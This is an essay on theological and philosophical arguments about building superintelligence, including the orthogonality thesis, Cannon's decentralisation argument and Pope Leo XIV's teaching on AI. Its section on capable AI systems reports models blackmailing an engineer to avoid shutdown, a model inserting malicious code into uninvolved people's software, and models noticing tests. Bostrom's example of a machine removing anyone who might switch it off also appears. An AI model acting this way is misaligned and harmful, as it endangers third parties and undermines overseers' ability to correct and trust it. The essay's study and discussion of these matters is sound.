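Cannon (2012), in *Would It Be Moral to Create a World like Ours?*, argues that the risk of evil may be justified, although he says that nothing could justify particular evils. A creator who wanted new compassionate creators, and not extensions of itself, would have to give up control gradually, as parents do with a growing child. He uses the same reasoning to defend having children and building artificial general intelligence. But parents do step in when a toddler runs toward traffic, and an infant who dies of Tay-Sachs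 disease, one of Schwitzgebel's examples, never gets the chance to become a creator. Cannon could appeal to resurrection, but that would bring in a religious belief the argument was supposed to do without.

Combining the two halves of the argument makes the problem worse. The more compassionate a civilisation is, the less willing it should be to create worlds with plagues and famines. But decentralised power would make a ban on such worlds hard to enforce. Even if most members of a superhuman civilisation refused to make them, the few who felt less compassion could make a great many, and the people in those worlds would owe their existence to these few.

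Dainton, in *Natural evil*, uses this possibility to defend traditional belief. He suggests that God created the fundamental level of reality, and that fallible programmers later created our world and are to blame for its diseases and earthquakes. Dainton compares this with the teaching of Basilides, a second-century Gnostic who held that lesser beings made our world and that the true God sent Christ to rescue people from their power. *Omission Theodicy* (2025) objects that such accounts weaken the doctrine that God created our universe. Dainton's account also conflicts with Cannon's theology, because the beings Dainton blames are the ones Cannon calls God.

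Cannon's God is natural, has a history, and probably had creators too. This fits the Latter-day Saint belief that God was once as humans are now. When his friend could find no place in the argument for the God of Christianity, Judaism or Islam, Cannon replied that believers can read traditional terms such as "all-good" as human approximations. He sees Jesus as the best example of what people should become, but believes that Jesus had two biological parents. Most Christians could accept the whole argument and still say that it leads only to another creature, since they believe God would have made the superhuman civilisation as well. Chalmers would not want to worship a simulator, and a Baptist would also refuse because the simulator would be a creature.

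### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there probably is a "cosmic host", one or more entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence. The host might consist of alien civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or a divine being. It may want humans to build a superintelligence that respects its norms, because such a machine could understand and follow them better than people can. Bostrom thinks the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds one. He thinks it would mind a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety mechanisms less than governments imposing a six-month global moratorium, which might become permanent.

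Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, restates Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host". The Christian Transhumanist Association's podcast episode *God & the Cosmic Host with Lincoln Cannon* advertises Cannon's explanation of why Bostrom has "found God". Bostrom's claim is much weaker, because the cosmic host could be a distant civilisation that had nothing to do with our origins, or a superintelligence that humans have yet to build. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom's assumptions about the motives of advanced minds need better support.

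If God wanted superintelligence, Christians would have a strong reason not to renounce it permanently. But Bostrom says only that the host may want superintelligence, and he thinks the host might prefer none to a hostile one. A believer who wants to know God's wishes about AI has little reason to prefer these guesses to Scripture or the church.

### What renunciation would cost

People who want and expect humanity to stay within its present limits forever have to give up the Courage Assumption, and with it the argument's support for trusting that a compassionate civilisation created the world. Cannon presents this loss as the religious consequence of permanent renunciation. It is serious for someone who came to believe through this argument, and Cannon, who was once an atheist, says similar ideas helped bring him back to faith. But it matters little to a Catholic or a Baptist, because their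 trust in God never depended on a forecast about technology.

A believer who accepts Cannon's reasoning could consistently think that a superhuman civilisation created our world and still hold that humans should renounce superintelligence. The share of people who live in created worlds depends on what civilisations in general do, and ours is only one of them. Renouncing superintelligence would remove some of the evidence for a creator but could not change whether our world had one.

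Belief in a simulated world might even be a reason to hold back. Bostrom noted that simulating a posthuman civilisation could take an enormous amount of computing power, so the simulators might end our world just as we were about to become posthuman. Cannon's argument does not imply a duty to hurry, either. Its Courage Assumption has no deadline and requires humanity to survive, so a moratorium that lowered the risk of extinction would make the assumption more likely to be true.

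A person can also renounce AI and keep the Courage Assumption, because Cannon's definitions in Version 3.4 do not mention machines. Superhumanity means descendants of humanity whose intelligence exceeds that of their ancestors in every way, and they might reach that level through genetic engineering, better medicine or many generations of slow improvement. This option is open only to people who object to artificial minds specifically, rather than to any mind far greater than a human one, since enhanced descendants would have such minds.

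The Fecundity Assumption is another problem for anyone who takes this approach. A simulated world full of conscious people would contain billions of artificial minds, so someone who thinks it wrong to make even one could hardly hope that our descendants will make many such worlds. That leaves only physical worlds, and Bostrom's calculations give no reason to expect 99 of those.

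## Whether greater intelligence tends toward goodness

If a mind far more intelligent than any human's would also be kinder, building it would be much less dangerous than it sounds. Cannon's Compassion Argument made a similar claim about whole civilisations. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a single mind could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, which gives opponents of superintelligence a non-theological reason not to build it. Redding and Cannon have both answered Bostrom, but they disagree about how much of his thesis is true and what would make a superintelligence safe.

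### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a means to another goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. An agent's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. He thinks machines with goals like these would be easier to build than one with human values.

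Bostrom argues that a machine could be very intelligent without recognizing that its goal is pointless. He can draw on the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and lack the faculty for grasping them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this is irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that such a man could still be brilliant at planning.

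Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same things, including their own survival, better technology and more resources. A machine with a strange goal might therefore interfere with people. A machine that calculates pi, for example, can always use another computer, so it would have a reason to take materials that people need and to get rid of anyone who might switch it off.

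Together the two theses support refusing to build a superintelligence, because they make its goodness depend on the skill of its makers. If the makers get the goal wrong, greater intelligence only makes the machine better at pursuing it. But the orthogonality thesis also counts against renouncing superintelligence permanently. If nearly any goal is compatible with great intelligence, so is the welfare of one's neighbours, and Bostrom allows that deliberate effort might produce a machine that values it. Someone who rules out superintelligence forever on these grounds must also assume that nobody could ever know they had succeeded in building such a machine.

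Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Someone can therefore accept the thesis and still think that intelligence usually brings goodness, but not that it always does.

### Redding's claim that intelligence is alignment

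Redding makes the stronger claim in *Playing God*, an April 2024 talk in which he argues that the Catholic and Orthodox traditions reject the orthogonality thesis. He begins with the old joke about how many angels can dance on the head of a pin, which he treats as a serious question about how intelligence relates to matter. His answer to the alignment problem, the task of giving AI good goals, is that "intelligence itself is alignment".

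Redding first supports this with the Trinity, the Christian teaching that God is three persons, Father, Son and Spirit. Theologians teach that the three do everything together. Redding contrasts them with the Hindu gods Brahma, Vishnu and Shiva, who respectively create, preserve and destroy, though he admits that he knows Hinduism only from Wikipedia. He thinks the Trinity's perfect unity suggests that intelligence by its nature converges on one purpose.

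The doctrine of the Trinity cannot support that conclusion. In classical theology, the three persons share one nature and therefore one will. They did not reach agreement through clear thinking, as separate minds might, so their unity is no evidence that separate minds would agree. Reasoning from God to a machine also ignores the distinction between Creator and creature.

Redding also draws support from a passage by David Bentley Hart, an Eastern Orthodox theologian and philosopher. Hart holds that all of a rational being's desires arise within a deeper desire for what is good, true and beautiful, which is ultimately a desire for God. In his view, people choose badly when something distorts their reason, and the better they know the good, the more they long for it and the freer they become. Redding finds the same idea at the end of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, where the poet sees God as three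 circles and feels his desire and will turning with the love that moves the stars.

However, Hart's passage is about knowing the good and Bostrom's thesis is about planning, so both could be right. Bostrom deliberately chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality", because some philosophers use "rationality" to include caring about the right things. A being that saw the good perfectly might be bound to love it, while a machine could design new viruses without seeing the good. Redding needs the further premise that skill at science and planning brings knowledge of the good, and Hart's passage does not supply it.

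Christians have also disagreed about the will. The medieval Franciscan John Duns Scotus taught that it can refuse what the intellect presents as best. The Letter of James in the New Testament says that even the demons believe in God and shudder.

### Satan and the two kinds of meme

Redding acknowledges this difficulty. In some accounts Satan was second only to God, so he should have been the last creature to rebel. Redding answers that Satan "is not a superintelligence at all" but something more like a beast, a virus or a parasite. He cites the New Testament scholar N. T. Wright, who calls Satan a sub-personal force, and the Catholic thinker René Girard, who wrote that Satan has no real being and exists only as a parasite on humankind. Dante's Satan fits this description, since he is stuck in ice at the bottom of hell, gnawing on the dead, and the wind from his wings freezes the ice that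 holds him.

Redding regards this as a kind of consensus among people who have thought about the problem. But Thomas Aquinas, the most influential medieval Catholic theologian, argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that the fallen angels kept all their natural knowledge and entirely lost the kind that produces love for God. This is close to Bostrom's picture of enormous understanding combined with a bad will. A Catholic can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis without abandoning classical theology.

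Redding's answer is also less comforting than he makes it sound. If something without a real mind can do all the harm that Christians blame on Satan, an AI could cause a catastrophe without being truly intelligent. If no evil being counts as truly intelligent, "intelligence itself is alignment" becomes true by definition, and engineers would have to find out whether a machine was good before they could call it intelligent.

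Redding puts his theology in modern terms using *The Selfish Gene* (1976), in which the biologist Richard Dawkins explained evolution as competition among replicators, things that get copied. In this account, an organism's own genes differ from a parasite's in their "path to the future". A rabbit's genes reach the next generation through its sperm or eggs, so they generally do well when the rabbit does, but a virus that fleas carry from rabbit to rabbit can do well even if the rabbit dies.

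Dawkins also coined the word "meme" for an idea that spreads from mind to mind, and the physicist David Deutsch later described two ways it can do so. People may examine an idea, find it true, useful or beautiful, and pass it on, or the idea may spread by disabling their judgement. Redding, following Deutsch, expects ideas of each kind to reinforce one another over many generations, so that the two kinds compete in every mind. He concludes that alignment is a property of ideas and the ways they spread more than of particular organisms or machines.

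Redding's claim that these alliances form "necessarily" is too strong for both genes and ideas. In fruit flies, a group of genes called Segregation Distorter is passed on through sperm, as other genes are, but gains an unfair advantage by disabling sperm that do not carry it. True ideas can also serve bad purposes. A burglar has as much reason as a locksmith to pass on an accurate account of how locks work, and removing errors from that account through rational criticism would not make the burglar honest.

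Redding advises engineers not to hard-code desires into AI, because a few generations of change would remove them. He wants people to engage AI systems in "relationships of reason and communication and love and trust". Bostrom's reasoning suggests the opposite danger, because an agent that wants to achieve its goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal. A machine that had learned bad values might therefore be very hard to reform.

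The advice is also hard to reconcile with the claim Redding derives it from. If intelligence is alignment, a sufficiently intelligent machine should need no upbringing. A machine that needs good company to turn out well could also turn out badly, as Bostrom warned.

### Hart on whether machines can have minds

Redding applies Hart's account of the will to computers, but Hart does not believe that a computer can have a will. Almost a year before Redding's talk, in *The myth of machine consciousness makes Narcissus of us all*, Hart advised anyone inclined to fear AI to fear it "not because it is becoming conscious, but because it never can". Mind Matters (2023) dates the piece to 22 May 2023.

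Hart gives his reasons at length in another version of the essay, *The Pool of Narcissus*, published by Das Goetheanum. In Ovid's poem, Narcissus falls in love with his own reflection in a pool, and Hart thinks people make the same mistake when they see a mind in a computer. He argues that a program has meaning only for the people who write and use it, just as the meaning of a book is in the minds of its writer and readers, not in its paper and ink. The machine, in his view, contains only physical traces and nothing that resembles thought. He adds that Charles Babbage's "analytical engine", a mechanical computer designed in the nineteenth century, could in principle do anything a modern computer does, though it might need centuries. He had already expressed this view in *The Experience of God*, where he points out, in a passage quoted by Mars Hill Audio, that a camera does not look at pictures.

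In Hart's account of the will, a rational being is drawn to the good because it is aware of it. If he is right that machines are aware of nothing, this account does not apply to AI. He accepts that an AI might have enormous powers and act as if it had purposes of its own, and he warns that it would have no conscience for people to appeal to. His view of machines is therefore close to Bostrom's, since it implies that they could become more powerful without becoming good.

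Hart's view also undermines the rest of the talk, because nobody can have a relationship of love and trust with a reflection. Redding's advice also depends on memes, which Hart ridicules as "little fragments of intentionality" that somehow existed before there was any intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about something).

Redding could accept what Hart says about the will and reject what he says about machines. A critic can dispute Hart's argument about machines by replying that a single brain cell does not contain any meaning either. But Redding would then need his own reason to believe that computers can have wills that long for the good. Youngblood offered one to Latter-day Saints, who believe that spirit is a kind of matter. Catholics cannot use it, because their church teaches that God creates each human soul directly.

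Hart's position does not settle whether people should build a superintelligence. If machines have no natural tendency toward goodness, their safety depends entirely on design and control, which favours caution. But a mindless machine is hardly a rival to God, so a believer who accepts Hart's view has less reason to think that building one usurps God's place.

### Cannon's three steps

Cannon's answer survives Hart's objection because he defines intelligence as the power to achieve goals in many contexts and says it need not be conscious. He first disagreed with Bostrom about the limits on which goals a mind can have. Bostrom had acknowledged that a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind able to modify itself would not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wanted to be stupid. In 2012 he called such constraints weak. Cannon replied in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality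 Thesis?* (2014) that they exclude so many combinations of minds and goals that, strictly speaking, they defeat the thesis.

In *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, Cannon (2015) proposed a replacement for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. As minds become more complex, more final goals become possible for them, although some remain out of reach. Humans, for instance, are more complex than butterflies but may be incapable of some goals that suit a butterfly. An intelligence that wanted to annihilate its surroundings also might not last long. The hypothesis still allows for a superintelligence that cares only about pi, and Cannon does not claim otherwise. He warns that people too readily assume a superintelligence will share their goals, and that this carelessness could lead to suffering and destruction. He and Bostrom differ mostly in emphasis about which minds are possible.

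Cannon's more original claim is about superintelligences that last. He thinks they will probably have to cooperate, and Cannon (2021), in *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving*, derives a recommendation from this in three steps:

1. The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis: the more complex an intelligence is, the less anyone can predict its final goals. Superintelligences are therefore especially unpredictable, and so especially hard to trust.
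2. The Convergence Hypothesis: every intelligence needs resources. One that can get them alone may or may not harm others in doing so. One that needs other people's help or permission will include cooperation in its plans, which makes it more predictable.
3. The Decentralization Hypothesis: people should therefore spread power widely enough that intelligences have to cooperate to get what they need.

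The second step uses Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence as grounds for hope, which Bostrom had warned against. A machine that cooperated with people only because doing so helped it calculate pi would destroy them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits that way. Cannon can reply that this is why power must stay spread out. But people would then be safe only while the balance of power lasted, since the machine's goals would not have changed.

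Cannon's second step also treats predictable behaviour as trustworthy. A protection racket is predictable, and shopkeepers cooperate by paying it, but that doesn't make it trustworthy. Cannon considers a related objection, that agents with limited power can still act immorally. He answers that morality is essentially cooperation, so whatever encourages one encourages the other. This answer has the same problem as the Compassion Argument, because superintelligences that have to cooperate with one another may not have to cooperate with humans.

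He also replies to critics who think centralised power is too fragile to worry about. He says it can do great damage in a short time, and that humanity cannot survive unlimited damage. Other critics fear that breaking up central power leads to tribal warfare. He answers that tribalism splits power but leaves it concentrated within some of the fragments, whereas real decentralisation is designed to spread it through the whole system. The distinction is fair, but he does not explain how the design would stop one AI from improving faster than the rest and pulling ahead.

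### What each answer means for building

Redding holds that a mind's own grasp of the good makes it safe, so even a superintelligence with no rivals could be trustworthy if it understood the good clearly. Cannon would regard that machine as the worst case, because nothing would force it to cooperate. Redding's view implies that engineers should make AI more intelligent and treat it well, while Cannon's implies that they should avoid giving any one system a commanding lead, however well they have treated it.

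Redding does not discuss the many stages a machine would have to pass through before its knowledge of the good was complete. Even if complete knowledge would make the machine good, the most dangerous stage might come in the middle, when it was clever enough to do great harm but still understood the good poorly. Someone could take this as a reason to hurry through the middle stage or as a reason never to enter it, and Redding's theology gives no grounds for choosing between the two.

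He comes closest to asserting a duty to build AI at the end of the talk, where he says that intelligence is part of the path toward God and that people should uplift and support it. Parents and teachers already do this for existing minds, so supporting intelligence does not obviously require creating a new kind.

Whether Cannon's reasoning supports building superintelligence depends on how it arrives. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If he is right, Cannon's three steps count against building it until something exists that could hold it in check, which amounts to a conditional moratorium. If several superintelligences of similar strength are likely to appear together, alongside humans enhanced enough to bargain with them, the same steps permit building them. Cannon also uses decentralisation to argue against bans on AI, but a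 ban that prevented one company from gaining total control would serve the purpose he gives for decentralisation here.

### How capable AI systems behave

Nobody can yet test these claims on a superintelligence, but researchers have studied how increasingly capable models behave, and some of their findings are reassuring. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", but the post was mainly about why its author remained very worried about future ones.

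Earlier research found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train such behaviour out of Anthropic's Claude models. Training on examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma worked about as well with far less data, and the improvement carried over better to other tests.

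Redding could fairly cite this in support of his advice, since teaching reasons did more than drilling good behaviour. But it does not support his claim about intelligence, because the researchers changed what the models learned while leaving their general ability much the same, and the models' conduct still changed a great deal. One model also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that its better conduct came partly from a character it had learned to play, not simply from its ability to reason.

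Later findings are less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This leaves people with less evidence of why a model acted as it did, which makes the trust that Redding recommends harder to justify.

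During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software belonging to real people uninvolved in the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, investigated the failure and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models were off.

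*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then replayed the situation in simulations. The model often attacked, even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

A system that can identify an action as harmful but takes it anyway looks like a counterexample to Redding. Hart would answer that the model knew nothing and only produced the words. Redding might answer that its reason was distorted, because it often concluded on bad grounds that its targets were simulated, much as people talk themselves into thinking a wrong is harmless. Either answer may be correct, but if believers can explain every act of misconduct as a lack of true understanding, engineers cannot use their theory to predict how the next model will behave.

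No study of current models could refute the orthogonality thesis, because a malign system would still be possible no matter how many well-behaved ones existed. A single superintelligence with terrible goals would confirm the thesis, but that might happen too late for the knowledge to be useful. Hart's claim that machines have no inner life is even harder to test, because he already expects them to imitate one convincingly.

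The weaker claim that more intelligent systems *tend* to behave better can be tested, though the evidence so far is hard to interpret. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Developers also improve safety training between generations, so the better conduct may not come from greater intelligence. To separate the effects of intelligence and training, researchers would have to make a model more capable without changing its moral training, then observe it when it did not suspect a test.

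Testing Cannon's prediction would require a different experiment, with many AI systems of similar power and humans among them. Researchers would have to observe them long enough to see whether the need to cooperate lasts and whether it includes cooperating with the humans.

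## Human dignity and the prospect of posthuman successors

Even if engineers built a superintelligence that treated everyone well, many Christians would still worry about how its existence would affect human beings. People might start to value one another by comparison with the machine, or to think of humanity as a stage on the way to something better. The most authoritative statement of this worry is in Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), released on 25 May 2026.

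Leo teaches that human dignity comes from God and does not depend on what a person can do. Several Christians who welcome advanced AI share this belief but draw a very different conclusion. Some even accept the prospect of posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them that are different enough to count as a new kind.

### What Leo finds missing in machines

The ethicist Carolina Sanz de la Fuente summarises Leo's account of AI in an exchange with Ted Peters, *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente* (2026). Leo holds that AI has no moral conscience and cannot judge right and wrong. It imitates some human skills, mainly those that involve processing data. It has no feelings or inner growth through experience, and improves only by taking in more data and adjusting to feedback. Leo does not consider AI morally neutral, because each system reflects its designers'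 ideas.

Nothing on this list is a problem-solving skill. On Leo's view, a machine could make discoveries that no human had managed and still have no conscience or inner life. Progress in AI therefore does not refute him, and his account gives no grounds for thinking that superintelligence is impossible.

Leo's main concern is what people will do to one another with such machines. He writes of "new forms of dehumanization" and of a duty "to remain profoundly human". Under Pope Francis, the Vatican had already made the dignity of every human being the test for AI and applied it to developers, owners, operators, regulators and users. Leo applies the test to many practices, including companies concentrating power in their own hands, evaluations leaving humans out, and machines imitating care and friendship.

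He considers transhumanism and posthumanism too varied for a single verdict, and likens them to an "archipelago of conceptual islands", a phrase that the Christian Transhumanist Association quotes in *On the Magnificence of Humanity*. Posthumanism is the looser family of views, which question the special place of human beings or look beyond them. He objects to the extremes. He argues that once people see the human condition as an obstacle, they may decide that some lives are worth less than others, and ask the most vulnerable to make "necessary sacrifices" to improve the species. This could happen without any machine harming anyone. For example, a society that came to regard ordinary intelligence as a defect might become reluctant to pay for the care of people with severe learning disabilities.

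Leo writes that people "are not confined by the boundaries of their own nature" and that God calls them to surpass themselves through "their fulfillment in love". A woman who nurses her dying father for three years may surpass herself in this sense even as she becomes poorer, more tired and less capable, and a superintelligence could not do that for her.

If Leo is right about fulfilment, nobody needs superintelligence to become what God wants them to be. That is an argument against a religious duty to build it for the sake of human perfection. It is a weaker objection to Redding's argument from love of neighbour, because the same woman would presumably want a cure for her father, and Leo's idea of fulfilment gives her no reason to refuse one that a machine discovered.

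### Governed use, a slowdown and some refusals

Six months before the encyclical, Leo sent a greeting to a conference of people who build AI for the Catholic Church. In the greeting, reproduced in the Vatican's *Message of the Holy Father* (2025), he describes AI as coming from the creative capacity that God has entrusted to people, and says that innovation "can be a form of participation in the divine act of creation". Hefner or Redding could have written this, so both sides of the dispute over superintelligence can start from the premise that people create with God.

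Catholics who accept Leo's premise that making an AI can be a way of sharing in God's creating cannot easily object that making one in itself usurps God's role. But Leo wrote only "can be", and he added that every design choice "expresses a vision of humanity", so an AI whose design expressed contempt for people would presumably not qualify. His examples were also modest: algorithms for Catholic schools, tools for compassionate healthcare, and platforms for telling the Christian story. A Catholic who wants to extend the premise to superintelligence has to show that it belongs with these examples.

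Leo called in the encyclical for strong regulation and a slowdown in AI development, Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*. On his way home from France in September 2026, Leo told reporters that he was not in "panic mode", but that people should take seriously the experts who fear AI could escape control. Wysocki (2026) points out in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that Leo had raised the idea of a pause long before that month's public argument about one.

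At the end of October he went further and wrote that AI must be "disarmed". *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he was urging governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move toward a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had warned in August that the world was close to letting machines target people on their own. Leo used "disarmed" mainly to insist that humans keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, rather than to demand that AI be dismantled.

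In the same statement, Leo said that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI. He also preferred a reliable system that serves people to an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This is a serious objection to building superintelligence now, but it would no longer apply if engineers could adequately foresee and control the consequences. Leo wants AI use governed, its development slowed, and particular applications banned outright, but he does not call in these statements for renouncing the technology permanently.

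A superintelligence might nonetheless be unable to meet one of his conditions. He requires that human oversight of grave decisions always be "effective, informed, and responsible", but the people overseeing a superintelligence might not understand its reasons well enough for their oversight to be informed. If a hospital's superintelligence recommended withdrawing treatment from a patient for reasons no doctor could follow, a doctor could approve the recommendation only on trust.

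A defender of building advanced AI can reply that patients give informed consent to operations they could never perform. They need to know the risks, the alternatives and the likely results, but not the anatomy. But patients also have other surgeons, medical boards and courts to check their surgeon, while an independent check on a superintelligence might have to come from another superintelligence. Leo's condition therefore restricts which decisions people may hand over more clearly than what they may build. A superintelligence that only proposed drug designs, which human researchers then tested in the usual way, could satisfy the condition.

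Leo also wrote in October that the future of AI was "not pre-determined", whereas Hefner and the Christian Transhumanist Association treat more advanced AI as inevitable. If Leo is right, Christians can't excuse their part in building such machines by saying that somebody else would have built them.

### The transhumanist case against Christian humanism

The Christian Transhumanist Association agrees with much of the encyclical. In *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, it says that AI may destroy livelihoods, erode culture and evolve beyond human control, and that its development is "increasingly reckless". It compares AI to nuclear technology, which can supply power or destroy cities depending on who has it. It also adopts the encyclical's question of what these technologies will do for the least among us.

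The association disagrees with Leo about which philosophy should guide Christians through the danger. Leo recommends a Christian humanism that welcomes science and technology and directs them to a higher calling. The association calls this position laudable but describes it as a Renaissance philosophy that may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age. It thinks Christian transhumanism has those tools because its adherents can take what is sound from both humanism and secular transhumanism.

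The reflection doesn't say which tools it means. It recommends seeking the truth, resisting misinformation, educating others and acquiring spiritual, theoretical, technical and practical wisdom. Renaissance humanists recommended most of these too, and a Catholic could do all of them without becoming a transhumanist. To show that Leo's philosophy is inadequate, the association would need a case in which humanism gives the wrong answer, or none, and Christian transhumanism gives a better one. Radical life extension might be such a case, but the reflection doesn't discuss it.

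The remaining difference is partly one of wording. The association hopes humanity will become "more than human" through fulfilment in faith, hope and love, which is nearly what Leo wrote. A reader who commented on the reflection asked why it did not say "more fully human", since "more than human" might suggest that God's creation of humans was not enough. A person can become more fully human by growing in love, without gaining any new abilities. Wanting to become *more than* human apparently means wanting something else as well, and if that is greater intelligence or power, the association and Leo disagree about more than wording.

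Cannon (2026) rejected Christian humanism two months before the encyclical appeared. *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism* replies to an article in the Christian magazine *Comment* that presented Christian humanism as the corrective to transhumanism, posthumanism and anti-humanism. Cannon thinks the article mistakes "a conservative pit stop for the destination". The article also described transhumanism as a wish to escape creatures' dependence on their creator, a description he calls common but reductive. He defines transhumanism as the ethical use of technology to enhance human abilities.

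This definition protects Cannon from Leo's charge of contempt for human limits, since a person can want to improve something without despising it, as a teacher does when she wants her pupils to read better. But calling present humanity a pit stop raises the question of what happens to people who never get any further.

Cannon draws his answer from his upbringing. In *How a Mormon Kid Recognized That He's a Transhumanist* (2017), he recalls his parents teaching him that the God he could become was one whose members "raise each other together" rather than one who would rise above others in hubris. On this account, every human being has worth, regardless of intelligence, because all have the same parentage and the same potential. Leo would reject the theology, but the two may differ little in practice on how to treat the weak, since a Latter-day Saint who left disabled people behind to become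 superhuman would betray the kind of God Cannon hopes to become.

### Peters's debate about a posthuman species

Peters moved the discussion from enhancement to replacement in the summer and autumn of 2026 with a series of debates on his Substack newsletter. He asked theologians and ethicists whether society should support the advance of AI "for enhancing humanity and even generating a posthuman species". He subtitled each debate "Should we confer dignity on the superintelligent posthuman?" The participants included Noreen Herzfeld and the Jewish philosopher Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a critic of transhumanism.

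The proposition and the subtitle raise the separate questions of whether to make a being and how to treat it once it exists. Someone can believe that a posthuman would deserve full respect and also that nobody should make one.

Calvin Mercer, who teaches religious studies at East Carolina University and has written about transhumanism for nearly two decades, defended the proposition in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer* (2026). He derives both human dignity and the human calling to be co-creators and stewards from the image of God. He agrees with Leo that people's value does not depend on intelligence, productivity or technological power. Because that value comes from God, he argues, believers can accept even radical enhancement without feeling threatened by it.

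Mercer accepts that embodied human beings have a unique worth before God. He thinks people confuse this with the claim that only beings of the present human kind could matter spiritually or morally. He suspects that people who hold the latter view are attached to their own form of life out of fear or ego.

Mercer supports this view with two comparisons. The apostle Paul wrote that the dead would rise with a "spiritual body", imperishable and powerful, so Christians already believe that a person can change radically and remain the same person. Theologians who discuss intelligent aliens have generally included them in their theology without supposing that they would diminish God's glory or human worth. Mercer asks for the same generosity toward posthumans. He can imagine them living in harmony with humans, since an oak, a sparrow and a person are each precious in God's creation.

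The comparison with aliens is a good answer to the objection that a second intelligent species would insult the first, but it doesn't show that people may create one. If aliens exist, God made them without human help, and humans are not responsible for any suffering or danger that came with them. The comparison with resurrection has a similar limit. Christians expect God to transform people who already exist and to leave none of the faithful behind, whereas a laboratory that produced a posthuman species would add new beings to the world. Paul's words make enhancement thinkable, as Mercer says, but they have little to do with the second half of the proposition.

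Mercer claims less than the proposition suggests. He says that embracing these possibilities is a legitimate position, but that Christian theology does not require it. He also insists on responsible governance and warns that technology can become an idol. Peters replied mainly by agreeing with the warning, and asked, "Need I say more?" He could also have addressed whether coexistence is likely, since sparrows, for example, have not always done well alongside humans.

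Sanz de la Fuente also answered yes, though she is more critical of Leo. She divides the evils on his list into those people practised long before AI and those AI introduced.

| Older than AI, though AI may make them worse | New with AI |
|---|---|
| Economic decisions that consider only efficiency and profit | Machines that imitate care and personal relationships |
| Power concentrated in private companies | Unclear accountability for what AI systems do |
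| Environmental destruction | A small group deciding which values AI follows |
| Disinformation and inequality | Fragmented education |
| Exploitation and human trafficking | Digital addiction |

The sorting helps because giving up AI would not cure the evils in the first column. But an old evil can be a good reason to restrict a new tool. People committed arson before they had petrol, and shops still have reason to be careful about selling petrol by the can to strangers. Some entries could go in either column. For example, when a few companies decide which values AI follows, they are using concentrated power, an old problem.

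Her deeper criticism is that Leo defends human dignity by placing humans above the rest of nature. She calls this anthropocentrism and asks how it could be part of the solution when it helped cause the environmental crisis. But something that causes harm can also help repair it, as when a surgeon uses a knife to treat a knife wound. More importantly, anthropocentrism can mean that *only* humans matter or that *every* human matters. The first belief may well have encouraged people to destroy forests and overfish the seas. Leo's argument needs only the second, and he condemns environmental destruction.

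Sanz de la Fuente thinks the real cause of dehumanization is a lack of love and connection, whether with humans, nature or machines. She concludes that people should develop AI and posthuman life with agape, the New Testament's word for self-giving love, which rules out domination. But she also says that neither superintelligence nor a posthuman species would solve humanity's fundamental problems. Her argument removes an objection to making posthumans without giving a reason to make them. That may be enough to answer Leo, but it doesn't justify supporting a project that could be dangerous.

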